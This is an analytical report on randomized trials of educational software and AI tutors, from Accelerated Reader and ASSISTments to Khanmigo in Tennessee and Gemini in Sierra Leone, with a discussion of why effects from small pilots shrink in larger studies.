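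Four secondary schools ran the first trial themselves, which was unusual. The 349 pupils were in Year 7, aged 11 to 12, and had finished primary school behind in English. The schools randomly assigned 166 to start Accelerated Reader at once and the other 183 to wait. After 22 weeks, the first group was ahead by 0.24 SD on a standard reading test. Gorard, Siddiqui and See, in *Accelerated Reader* (2015), equate this to about three months' extra progress. Pupils eligible for free school meals gained 0.38 SD, but there were only 115 of them.

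Gorard and colleagues had little good research on Accelerated Reader to build on. Two earlier studies with positive results had 27 and 12 pupils, and others measured progress with the program's own tests. Gorard's trial was much better, but pupils used the software either in place of regular classes or after school. Some therefore probably got more reading time as well as the software, and the trial can't show which of the two helped.

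The foundation then paid for a trial in 181 primary schools, with over 12,000 pupils in Years 4 and 5, aged 8 to 10. Pupils in the Accelerated Reader schools made no more progress on average than pupils in the comparison schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Accelerated Reader* page gives the Year 5 result the foundation's highest security rating. Teachers and librarians were again very positive, and most believed the program had improved children's reading.

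Too many Year 4 pupils in the trial got top marks on the original reading test, so the evaluators discarded it, waited for the national tests at the end of primary school and asked the schools to continue the program for another year. *Accelerated Reader* (Sutherland, Broeks and colleagues, 2021) reports that some schools stopped for up to six months or did not run the program at all in the second year. But the schools had used the program largely as intended in the first year, and those that followed it more closely did not get better results.

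The comparison schools may matter more, because most of them gave children about as much reading time and nearly half were using other reading interventions. In a blog post for the foundation, its head of policy, Jonathan Kay, reasonably argued that the trial showed Accelerated Reader was no better than what similar schools were already doing, not that it does nothing. He also suggested that children would probably do worse if schools dropped the program and put nothing in its place. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

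The two trials also involved children of different ages, and the older children were all weak readers who had just changed schools. The foundation still lists Accelerated Reader as promising for that group. The later result therefore doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does mean that primary schools have no good reason to expect the program to raise reading scores. The evidence for 11-year-olds still comes from only four schools.

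### ASSISTments: a gain that held up

ASSISTments is a free homework website from Worcester Polytechnic Institute. A teacher assigns problems, often from the class textbook, and students type in their answers. The site marks each answer immediately and offers hints on some problems. The next day the teacher opens a grid, with a row for each student and a column for each problem, that shows which problems were hard and which wrong answers were common. Some teachers project the grid without names and go over the problems that many students got wrong. About 130,000 students used the site in 2022–23, according to a count by its founders reported in The Hechinger Report.

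The early experiments were small. One covered four days of lessons and had 28 students. Those who used ASSISTments scored 0.6 SD higher than those who did the problems on a worksheet, on a test that the experimenters had helped to write. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger trial in Maine. The researchers randomly assigned schools to use ASSISTments in grade 7 or to keep their usual homework, and analyzed 2,850 students in 43 schools. Teachers practiced for a year before the researchers measured anything. In the second year, students used the site for about 14 hours on average and worked through 967 problems.

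On a national standardized test, the ASSISTments students scored 0.18 SD higher than the control group. The difference was 0.29 SD for students who started in the bottom half and 0.12 SD for those who started in the top half. This is a strong study because the test was independent of the product and few schools dropped out. But the conditions were very favorable. Maine gave every seventh grader a laptop to take home, and a coach from the ASSISTments team visited nearly every teacher at least three times. Undergraduates had typed in the homework problems from every textbook the schools used.

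Researchers ran the replication in North Carolina, where the students were more diverse, and had local mathematics coaches support the teachers instead of the developers. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning* describes the plan. The team recruited 63 schools from 41 districts and randomly assigned them. As in Maine, the first year was for practice and the second was for evaluation.

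In the second year, 2019–20, the pandemic closed schools, the state canceled its spring test, and only 43% of the ASSISTments teachers kept using the site remotely. The researchers instead used the state test that the students took at the end of grade 8, a year after the program ended.

Students from the ASSISTments schools were still ahead, by 0.10 SD. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents' Achievement*, a summary of the published paper, reports that 21.5% of them reached proficiency, compared with 15.8% in the other schools. The What Works Clearinghouse's review, *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025), gave the trial the top grade for its design.

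The review covers 5,991 students, but Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments, an Online Study Tool*, a summary from a funder of the study, gives a total of 9,073, so many students may have had no usable grade 8 score. It is also unclear why the gain was smaller than in Maine, since the pandemic, the year's delay, the local coaches and the different students could each have reduced it. Most educational gains fade within a year, but this one was still there after a year that included school closures. ASSISTments has the most convincing record of the programs described here.

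ASSISTments is also one of the least ambitious of these programs. Students do their usual homework and find out immediately whether their answers are right, and their teacher knows what went wrong by the next day's class. The software isn't meant to teach the lesson or replace the textbook.

### Where teaching is weak

All these trials tested software against what reasonably well-equipped schools already offered. The best-known result from a very different setting is in *Disrupting Education?* (2019), by Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian, who held a lottery in Delhi for free places at after-school centers. The centers used Mindspark, a program that works out what a child can already do and sets work at that level. The 619 children in the lottery were mostly in the middle grades, and many were several years behind their schools' curriculum. After four and a half months,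 the lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher than the losers in math and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi.

Those effects are larger than in any of the American trials, and they came in far less time. Oreopoulos and Low treat Mindspark as a case of adaptive software replacing especially weak instruction. A child who can't yet subtract gets very little from a lesson on algebra, so almost any work at the right level is an improvement. In Delhi, the children who started furthest behind and lost the lottery learned almost nothing over the same months.

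Each of the winners' visits lasted about 90 minutes, half on the computer and half in a small group with a teaching assistant, so the trial tested this combination on top of school rather than the software alone. Muralidharan and Singh later tested the software in government schools in Rajasthan, during the normal school day, and found gains of about 0.2 SD in both subjects after 18 months. Students gained more slowly than in the Delhi centers, but this is still a good result for a program in ordinary schools.

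Devices without such a program did much less. One Laptop per Child was a campaign to give cheap, sturdy laptops to children in poor countries, and Peru adopted it on a large scale. *Technology and Child Development* (2017), by Julian Cristia and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of the program in about 320 rural primary schools there. The schools that received laptops went from about one computer for every eight students to more than one per student. Children used computers much more, at school and at home, but after about 15 months their math and language scores were no better than those of children in the other schools.

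The laptops Peru bought gave children access to games, e-books and general-purpose applications, but not to a course of practice matched to what each child was learning in class. An LLM tutor offers much more than a bare laptop, but a school that turns it on for every child and leaves them to find a use for it is similarly relying on access alone.

### The size of the gains, and what the better programs share

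Oreopoulos and Low, drawing on a 2020 review by Maya Escueta and colleagues and on several large trials, put the usual effect of math practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD. The trials above mostly fit this range. The effect of ASSISTments was within it both times, and the second-year effect of Cognitive Tutor algebra was at the top. The effect of the grade 6 products in the national trial started near the bottom and then fell below the range.

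The results of classroom software vary by product. A gain of 0.10 SD from a free website is a bargain, since the largest human tutoring programs average only slightly more at a far higher price. But the geometry course did harm, the primary school trial of Accelerated Reader found no effect, and most of the reading products in the national trial were indistinguishable from ordinary teaching. The 0.05 to 0.20 range applies to math. The reading programs in these trials have a weaker record, so the math range doesn't justify buying one.

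IXL says that 95 of the top 100 US school districts use its practice platform in classrooms, but Education Next's *The Practice Problem* reports that experts and educators now doubt whether IXL and other newer products, such as i-Ready, Zearn and DreamBox, are delivering the gains that early research seemed to support.

The successful programs share several features. ASSISTments and the Delhi centers both gave children regular practice at a set time, as homework or at the center. ASSISTments also put the teacher in charge of the work, and Barshay (2026), in the Hechinger Report column *Same researcher, opposite results*, identifies the same feature in a newer AI math tutor whose users scored higher. Mindspark taught children at their actual level. Oreopoulos and Low cite research finding that software helps most where schools set aside time for it and teachers build it into their lessons.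 Several of the successful programs also provided training and coaching for teachers.

It is easy to read too much into this list, because most of it comes from looking back at successful programs. Vendors trained nearly all the teachers in the national trial. Accelerated Reader schools had training, timetabled sessions and teachers who monitored the results, but their pupils made no more progress than pupils in the comparison schools. None of the large trials here tested these features separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

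Time spent on the software is a weaker guide to learning than it seems. Oreopoulos and Low say that most software goes largely unused unless schools give it structure, and many schools respond by setting a weekly target in minutes. Stanford's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) describes an analysis of 200,000 students who used a mastery-based math program for about six hours a year on average. Students who used it more had better scores, but the researchers suggest that teachers track students' progress through the program instead of their time on it. The analysis was not an experiment, but the advice fits the Cognitive Tutor logs, where students could spend hours on the software and still move on without mastering the topic.

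Schools also can't assume that software will help the children who are furthest behind. In Maine, weaker students gained more from ASSISTments, but in North Carolina there were signs that stronger students did. In Delhi, children at every level gained about the same amount. According to a recent study of Khan Academy cited by Oreopoulos and Low, weaker students appear to get less out of each hour of practice, although schools most often assign it to them.

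## Why do good pilot results shrink in larger studies?

Accelerated Reader produced a gain in a trial in four schools but none in a trial in 181. The gain from ASSISTments fell by almost half from a trial in Maine to one in North Carolina. Human tutoring also has smaller effects in larger programs. Effects normally shrink this way in education. The US Department of Education's Investing in Innovation Fund chose 67 programs to expand because earlier studies had found they worked, but only 12 produced significant gains at the larger scale (Kraft, *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, 2020).

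Good pilot results shrink partly because ordinary schools don't run a program as carefully as the pilot schools did. That is the usual explanation, but a program can lose most of its apparent effect even if every school runs it perfectly.

### Chance, and which pilots get noticed

Suppose an AI tutor really does raise scores by 0.05 SD, and its developer runs a pilot in which 100 students use it and 100 do not. By luck, one group will contain a few more strong students, or a few more who slept badly before the test. The standard error measures how far this luck typically moves the result. With 100 students in each group it is

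√(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14 SD

which is nearly three times the effect the developer is looking for.

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which in this pilot means about 0.28 SD. The true effect is 0.05 SD, so any statistically significant gain would be more than five times too large.

Suppose 1,000 developers ran this pilot, each with a tutor this good. About 54 would find a significant gain, averaging about 0.34 SD, and about 10 would find significant harm. The other 936 would find no significant effect, and many of them would not publish. A school district would therefore hear mostly about the 54. If those 54 developers then ran large trials, their results would average about 0.05 SD, even with the same tutors and teaching.

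For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d, a trial needs this many students in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the effect at 80%. For an effect of 0.05 SD, n is about 6,300. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students.

Most school trials need even more students, because they assign whole classes to each group. Children in the same class share a teacher and tend to have similar scores, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 children from 25 different classes. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 children in a class and a ρ of 0.15, the multiplier is 4.6, and the trial would need about 29,000 students, or 1,160 classes, in each group.

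Adjusting for earlier test scores can greatly reduce the number of students a trial needs. Much of the difference between two students' scores this spring was already there last spring, so subtracting what the earlier scores predict leaves less random variation to hide the tutor's effect. When earlier scores explain a share R² of the variation, the trial needs only (1 − R²) times as many students. A correlation of 0.8 between the two tests gives an R² of 0.64, which cuts 29,000 students to about 10,400, provided the earlier scores predict class averages as well as they predict individual scores. Oreopoulos and Low adjusted for each student's score at the start of the term for this reason. This adjustment is harder with young children because US state tests start in grade 3, so researchers who study first graders have to give their own test or recruit more classes.

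*Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (Sims, Anders and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much this problem inflated the results of 22 trials that England's Education Endowment Foundation had judged promising. For each trial, the researchers assumed a plausible true effect based on outside evidence, simulated many repeats, and compared the results of the repeats that would have looked promising with the assumed effect.

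The researchers' estimate of how much the promising results were inflated depends heavily on which studies they used for comparison. When they used studies of similar programs, the promising results were on average 52% too large, but they could find such studies for only 8 of the 22. When they used the average effect in US government trials, the promising results were about 5.5 times too large. They consider the government trials the fairer guide because the government publishes those results regardless of the outcome. Most of the promising programs probably did help, but by less than the trials reported. The researchers conclude that larger trials would show smaller effects even if schools delivered the programs perfectly.

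Inflated results also lead researchers to expect large effects and so design later trials that are too small (Gelman, 2023, *A chain as strong as its strongest link*). They may think a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect when the real chance is nearer 6%. The imaginary pilot above also has about a 6% chance of detecting its effect.

Pooling many studies doesn't solve the problem if the disappointing ones are missing. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, which combine the results of other studies. Most of these meta-analyses had reported significant gains from AI, according to the National Education Policy Center. Bartoš and colleagues found severe publication bias, meaning that favorable results were much more likely to be published, and extreme differences in results between studies.

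One of the best-known meta-analyses, by Wang and Fan, reported in 2025 that ChatGPT improves learning. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reanalyzed its data and found that the evidence for an effect disappeared after the adjustment. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to Government Technology. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) add that many of the underlying studies don't make clear what the comparison group did, and warn that the pooled figures could be too low as well as too high.

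### Who writes the test, and who pays for the study

*How methodological features affect effect sizes in education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) compared 645 studies of reading, math and science programs. Effects were about twice as large on tests the experimenters made as on independent tests, in small studies as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports. These factors overlap, since small studies often use their own tests, so the three doublings do not necessarily multiply to an eightfold exaggeration in a small published pilot with its own test.

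A test written by the developer covers what the program taught, often in the same format. If a fractions tutor explains everything with number lines and the test is full of them, students who used the tutor have an advantage that may not carry over to a state exam. In a 2023 review described by EdCentral, Wolf and Harbatkin sorted the tests in 373 studies by who had made them and how broad they were. Even after adjusting for study quality, they found larger effects on tests made by people with a stake in the program.

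Sims, Anders and colleagues defend narrow tests in *Experimental education research*. They point to a trial of worksheets that mixed different kinds of math problems instead of covering one kind at a time. A month later, the 54 classes took a surprise test that the trial's researchers had written to match the worksheets, and the classes with mixed practice scored 0.83 SD higher. On a broad test the effect would probably have been much smaller, and the trial might have missed it. A narrow test is therefore a good way to find out whether an idea works, but a school that wants to know whether its students will get better at math still needs a broad one.

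The developer's involvement seems to matter separately from the test. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of the same program in the What Works Clearinghouse's collection. When the developer had run or paid for the study, the average effect was 1.7 times as large as in independent studies. Wolf and colleagues are not sure why, but they found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. Independent researchers usually have to report to a funder whatever the result, while a company can choose not to release a bad one.

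### The 5 percent problem

Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) collects several results that companies report for heavy users of their products. In a Khan Academy study across 99 districts, students who used the site for at least 30 minutes a week did 0.26 SD better. The equivalent figures were 0.22 SD for i-Ready, 0.20 SD for DreamBox and 0.14 SD for IXL. But only 4.7% of the students in the Khan Academy study had used it that much, and Holt says the share was similarly low for the other products.

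Suppose Khan Academy's software caused the whole 0.26 SD gain for 4.7% of students and had no effect on the rest. The average gain across all students would then be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.012 SD. That would move the median student up by about half a percentile point, which a district that bought the software for everyone would be unlikely to notice.

The software probably did not cause the whole gain, because motivated students are more likely to practice. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of the math program Zearn were more likely to be white or Asian and to come from richer areas, although the Khan Academy study found no such pattern. Even in a randomized trial, the average effect on everyone offered a program (the intention-to-treat effect) can be much smaller than the effect on those who participate. Kraft cites a Chicago high school tutoring program that raised math scores by 0.23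 SD for students who received tutoring, but by only 0.13 SD across everyone offered it.

Federal rules do little to discourage the practice. Holt notes that schools spending certain federal funds must buy programs with evidence from at least 300 students, but the rules don't say what share of the students those 300 must make up. A company could meet the requirement by reporting results for only the most engaged 5% of 6,000 students.

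Teachers, schools and the program itself can all contribute to low use. A Harvard study of DreamBox found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. Some programs also discourage the children who need them. Holt describes a program that counted watching a video explanation as a hint and deducted points for it, so few students watched. In another class, a seventh grader clicked every answer in turn because she didn't understand a question that asked her to "isolate the variable".

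LLM tutors can at least explain a word like "isolate", and some can talk. Barshay reports on Goblins, an AI math tutor that 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, could use in 2025–26 if their teachers assigned it. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who solved fewer or none. Half the students reached that level, much more than 5%. But only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, and the study can't show that Goblins caused the higher scores.

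### Less support, and better-equipped comparison classes

A pilot often has extra money, enthusiastic teachers and a developer who is readily available to help. *A promising study is not a reliable predictor of success*, from the University of Zurich's Jacobs Center, argues that a program almost inevitably loses some of its effect without this support. Kraft points out that schools and teachers are also more likely to join a study if they expect to benefit, so the pilot schools may be the ones where the program fits best.

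The Education Endowment Foundation runs some trials under favorable conditions and others under ordinary ones, with less involvement from the developer. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) found average effects of 0.05 SD in the first group and 0.01 SD in the second. Effects do seem to be smaller with less developer support, though the second average comes from only 23 results, and the trials tested different programs. Less support can't explain most of the drop from a pilot's 0.3 SD, because even the well-supported trials averaged only 0.05 SD. These trials were large and used independent tests, and the foundation published them all. Much of a pilot's apparent effect probably disappears before the program reaches ordinary schools.

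Kraft argues that programs are hardest to expand when they require many people to change what they do. Schools can install air conditioning without asking teachers to change anything, but a new curriculum depends on every teacher. An LLM tutor falls between these two cases, because every school gets the same software but each teacher has to fit it into lessons.

A program can also look worse because the comparison group is getting something better than before. Early studies of preschool compared it with staying at home and found big gains. By the time researchers evaluated Head Start, the federal preschool program, most of the comparison children were attending some other center, which is one reason the effects were smaller. Head Start could have been as good for children as the earlier programs and still shown a smaller effect.

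In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, 14 of the 18 schools used software such as Waggle, IXL, Zearn or DeltaMath in their comparison sessions. Four of these schools used only software, and ten combined it with teaching or worksheets. Oreopoulos and Low warn that the trial can't isolate what the AI tutor added, since the practice exercises also differed between the groups. But this is the right comparison for a district that already pays for IXL and is deciding whether to switch.

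### How large are the effects that survive?

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected 141 randomized trials, with more than 1.2 million students in total, from the Education Endowment Foundation and its closest US government counterpart. Both funders selected programs they thought were promising, required researchers to register their plans in advance, and published every result. The average effect was 0.06 SD, or 0.04 SD when more precise trials counted for more.

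Even these trials were often too small. The margin of error averaged about 0.15 SD either way, so a trial that found the average gain of 0.06 SD would usually be consistent with anything from a loss of 0.09 SD to a gain of 0.21 SD. Only nine of the 141 trials had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged that 40% of the trials could not distinguish a useful program from a useless one. Sims and his co-authors found no real improvement in the precision of the English foundation's trials published up to 2025.

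Kraft gathered a broader set of 747 randomized trials, many of them small. The median effect on standardized tests was 0.10 SD, but it varied with trial size.

| Students in the trial | Median effect |
|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 0.24 SD |
| 101 to 250 | 0.12 SD |
| 251 to 500 | 0.15 SD |
| 501 to 2,000 | 0.09 SD |
| More than 2,000 | 0.03 SD |

Exaggeration explains only part of the difference between small and large studies, because researchers also tend to test expensive, intensive programs on small groups. Still, a developer's result of 0.24 SD from 100 students is typical for a trial of that size.

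Failure is also common. Kraft's *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* finds that 36% of the effects in such trials are below 0.05 SD. Many failures are probably never published.

Kraft argues that small effects can still be worthwhile. By fifth grade, students gain about 0.40 SD or less in a school year, and schools account for only about 40% of that. A full year of school, with more than 1,000 hours of teaching at over $10,000 per student, therefore adds roughly 0.16 SD. By comparison, 0.05 SD from a cheap program is impressive. Kraft proposes calling effects from 0.05 SD up to 0.20 SD medium, and costs under $500 per student low. On that scale, an LLM tutor that reliably delivered 0.05 SD for $15 would have a medium effect at low cost.

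An evaluation has to count class time as well as the license fee, and half an hour a week over a 36-week school year comes to 18 hours. A cheap program that adds 0.05 SD is also very hard to distinguish from one that adds nothing or does slight harm.

Trials are expensive, at about £500,000 each for the English foundation, so large quasi-experiments might help. Sims and his co-authors argue that for widely used programs, researchers could often learn more by comparing schools in national data. For 14 programs in English primary schools, such comparisons typically came within 0.03 SD of the randomized result. That is close, but 0.03 SD is more than half of the effect in question. The researchers add that the method works for comparing schools, but that comparing students who chose to use a product with those who didn't is much harder.

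### The marks of a result that is likely to last

A school looking at a study of an LLM tutor should check who ran it and who paid for it. An independent evaluation is best. If the developer paid, it helps to know whether the researchers were free to publish a bad result.

The researchers should also have preregistered the study, which means publicly stating beforehand which test they would use and how they would analyze the results. Otherwise they could try several tests and report the one that came out best.

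The study should be large, with thousands of students if possible, and report an intention-to-treat effect with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

The comparison group should have used what the school uses now, which may well be another practice program. The Khanmigo trial does well on most of these points. The researchers registered it in advance, Khan Academy did not fund it, most comparison groups used ordinary software, and the scores came from a test the district gives everyone.

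Finally, students should take the test without the AI, some time after they stop using it. This is the least common of the marks. Walker and colleagues report that some US studies of AI tools found gains on follow-up tests, but those tests came only three days to a week later, so it is not yet clear whether the gains last longer. Longer follow-up is possible, since students who used ASSISTments were still ahead a year after the program ended.

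Trials of LLM tutors have a further difficulty: the tutor may change partway through. On January 29, 2026, in the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Until then, students had to click an icon to open it. Because Oreopoulos and Low knew the date and had the message records, they could check whether students' use had changed, and they found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. A new underlying model could be harder to spot, since the screen might look the same.

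Researchers could ask the developer to freeze the product for the whole trial, but the result would go out of date even sooner. If the updates continue, the trial measures an average over several versions, which is closer to what schools get but can't show which version helped. A sensible minimum is for the developer to log every change to the model, the hidden instructions and the interface, so that researchers can check whether results changed after an update.

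After a disappointing trial, a developer can always say that the model has improved since, and sometimes this will be true. But a good result from an old model is out of date for the same reason, so a school should ask what has changed since the trial, whether the result was good or bad.

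## What have trials of LLM tutors found in the middle grades?

Most of the good research on generative AI in education comes from colleges. Of the 52 strong causal studies in the November 2026 review by Walker and colleagues, 42 tested tools that students use, but only five of those were in US K-12 schools. The March edition included 20 strong studies, none of which tested student tools in US K-12 schools.

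Only three of the review's five studies for grades 6 to 8 tested a tutor with middle schoolers. Two of those three tested the same reading and writing product, and the third covered a single math lesson. Of the other two studies, one had 58 high school students, and the other traced how students' practice on a math platform changed after ChatGPT came out. The review stops at June 2026, so it omits what is probably the longest trial of an AI tutor in US public schools, which came out that August.

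### Khanmigo in Tennessee

That trial took place in Hamilton County, Tennessee, the district around Chattanooga, where middle schoolers who are behind in math attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. Oreopoulos and Low worked with 18 schools over two years, from fall 2024 to spring 2026. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend the sessions practicing on Khan Academy, where students could open Khanmigo with one click. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in most schools used other software.

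The trial had about 2,500 students in 53 groups, 28 with Khanmigo and 25 without. Nearly every school had both kinds of group, so an unusually good principal or a richer neighborhood could not easily bias the result. The researchers measured learning with MAP, a standardized math test that the district gives every student three times a year.

Students in the program practiced about 30 minutes a week on average, although the timetable allowed more than two hours. Schools shortened or canceled sessions for assemblies, testing and staff absences, and some students had left the program.

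The program raised scores by 1.3 national percentile points each term. The gain was about 0.06 SD over a school year and 0.08 SD in the second year alone. Gains of that size would move the median student to the 52nd or 53rd percentile. The $2,000 human tutoring program in the Chicago-led trials achieved about the same gain, but this program needed only a $15 license and sessions that the district already staffed.

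The gain is only just distinguishable from chance. If the program had no effect, a gain per term at least this large would occur about 4% of the time by the standard calculation, and 5.1% of the time by a method designed for trials with few groups, which is just over the usual 5% cutoff. With its margin of error, the full-year gain ranges from roughly −0.01 to 0.13 SD.

Oreopoulos had planned the trial to detect a bigger effect. Its public registration, AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), gives 0.17 SD as the smallest effect the design could reliably detect. The finished trial was more precise, but it would still often have failed to detect a true effect of 0.06 SD. The registration also lists English scores as a main outcome, but the paper reports only math.

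Khan Academy used each student's MAP scores to choose exercises, so the practice may have matched MAP unusually well. The state math test has no such link to the software and will provide a useful check, but its results were not final when the paper came out.

#### Where the 0.14 comes from

Students leave the remedial program when their scores improve, so dropping them from the analysis would have removed the students who had gained the most. Oreopoulos and Low therefore kept everyone who had ever entered. By the last term, 40% of the students in the analysis were no longer attending the sessions, which lowered the average effect. To estimate the effect of a full year's participation, they divided the effect on everyone assigned by the average share of the year that students in the program grades spent in the program.

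| School year | Effect on everyone assigned | Share of the year in the program | Implied effect of a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 0.02 SD | 84% | 0.02 SD |
| 2025–26 | 0.08 SD | 61% | 0.14 SD |
| Both years | 0.06 SD | 72% | 0.09 SD |

The calculation assumes that students kept none of the program's benefit after they left. If they kept some, 0.14 SD is too high. The gap between the two years could also be due to chance, though students practiced nearly twice as long in the second year, about 11 hours compared with 6.

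The estimated effect was close to zero in grades 6 and 7 and about 0.10 SD in grade 8. The differences between grades are too imprecise to rely on, but they give no reason to assume that what worked for 14-year-olds would work for 11-year-olds.

### Practice or AI?

The trial can't isolate the AI tutor's effect, because students got Khan Academy's exercises along with it. A third group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo would have separated the two effects. According to the registration, the researchers gave everyone in the program Khanmigo to have the best chance of detecting an effect of the whole package.

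Without that third group, the best evidence comes from how students used the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low had message records for 563 students in the second year. The median student seldom turned to Khanmigo after a mistake and wrote to it on only a third of practice days. Between fall and spring, students still in the program raised their practice from 42 to 48 minutes a week, while their chats stayed at about 2.6 a week.

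The messages themselves were mostly brief:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

The off-task messages included a request for an essay about the history of pizza. The large share of bare answers could mean that students were making minimal effort, or it could reflect Khanmigo's design. The tutor is built to ask questions, and a child who replies "48" to a question about area is doing what it asked.

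The gains also look similar to those from Khan Academy without AI. Each hour of practice in Tennessee raised scores by about 0.007 SD. A separate study of the platform without Khanmigo found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 SD in classrooms where students mastered the most skills per hour of practice. Weaker students usually gain less per hour, so the Tennessee figure is high for this group, which leaves a small possibility that the tutor helped. Oreopoulos and Low credit the supervised sessions instead.

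Among students in the program, those who mastered more skills per week gained more. Among students who mastered skills at the same rate, the number of chats was unrelated to gains. Students chose how much to practice and chat, so this comparison can't prove what caused the gains. Still, all the evidence suggests that most of the gains came from practice. I don't think this shows that the tutor is useless, because most students hardly used it.

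Before the trial came out, Sal Khan told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most students. In his reply to the trial, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan treats 0.14 SD as the main figure and argues that 0.06 and 0.08 SD understate the result. His best point is that most students in the comparison group were using rival products, so Khan Academy faced a harder test than a comparison with nothing.

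His preference for 0.14 SD is less convincing. That figure comes from the better of the two years, and the matching figure for both years is 0.09 SD. He also describes it as the result for students who stayed in the program all year, but Oreopoulos and Low did not compare those students. They warn that doing so would bias the result, because the students who remain are the ones the program has helped least.

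Khan attributes the low use of the tutor to students' reluctance to seek help and an interface that waited for them to start it, rather than to limits in what Khanmigo could do. This distinction matters little to a school, because children can't learn from a tutor they don't use. Khan says all of Khan Academy's district partners will use the redesigned version this school year, which starts the tutor automatically. The Tennessee trial ended before the change, so it didn't test the redesign.

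### The same software with and without the AI

A second trial in the same district comes closer to answering that. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues built two versions of a math practice platform called NUMI. Both had short videos, exercises and worked solutions, but only one had an AI tutor, which stepped in after a mistake without waiting for the student to ask.

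Walker and colleagues report a trial of 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools. The students used NUMI for one class period in late March 2026 and took a four-question test about a week later. The platform randomly assigned each student to a version with or without AI. It also randomly assigned half the students to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before they could move on. The researchers expected the tutor to work best under this rule, because students who have to get the next question right have a reason to understand the last one.

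Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, and they needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer. But recovering took them nearly three minutes longer, so fewer of them reached the second set of exercises in the fixed class period.

The mastery rule on its own made students 28.7 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right on the first exercise, but they did no better a week later. Schools that judge software by how many skills its dashboard marks as mastered may therefore overestimate how much students retain.

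The AI had no clear effect on the delayed test overall. The best sign of learning came from students under the mastery rule, on the test question that matched the first exercise they had practiced. Those with the AI got it right 40.2% of the time, against 37.0% for those without. The two groups did not differ on the matching question from a topic they had not practiced. The 3.2-point gap could easily be luck, because it was one of several the researchers examined, and a gap that large would appear about 6.5% of the time even if the AI had no effect.

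Practicing the exercise without the AI or the mastery rule improved performance on the same kind of question by about 4.3 percentage points. If the 3-point gain from the AI is real, it is a good result for one lesson. Oreopoulos and colleagues call the results "not transformational", which seems right.

The NUMI trial is the cleanest comparison of an AI tutor with ordinary practice software in these grades, because the two groups used otherwise identical software. But it covered only one lesson and four questions, so it can't show what a year of use would do. The researchers built NUMI themselves, though they were academics with foundation and research-council funding and had nothing to sell. Schools can't buy NUMI's exact design from Khan Academy or anyone else.

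### Gemini in Sierra Leone

The largest gain from a randomized trial in these grades comes from Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks students questions and avoids simply giving solutions. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 math classrooms. Within each school, researchers randomly assigned about half the classrooms in each of grades 7 and 8 to use Gemini in two of their four weekly math lessons for eight weeks.

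In every lesson, teachers set the objective, wrote starting prompts for students, had them work in pairs at a shared device, and then led a discussion of what the class had learned. In each pair, one student typed while the other took notes and helped with the thinking.

Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher, which would move the median student to the 60th percentile. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, so the true effect could be as small as Khan Academy's or several times larger. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside firm, wrote the test and scored it without knowing which students had used Gemini. Half the questions covered topics from the weeks of the trial, and the rest covered broader material.

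Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) presented the gain more dramatically, as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. That conversion implies that students in comparable countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, which is partly why the number of years is so large.

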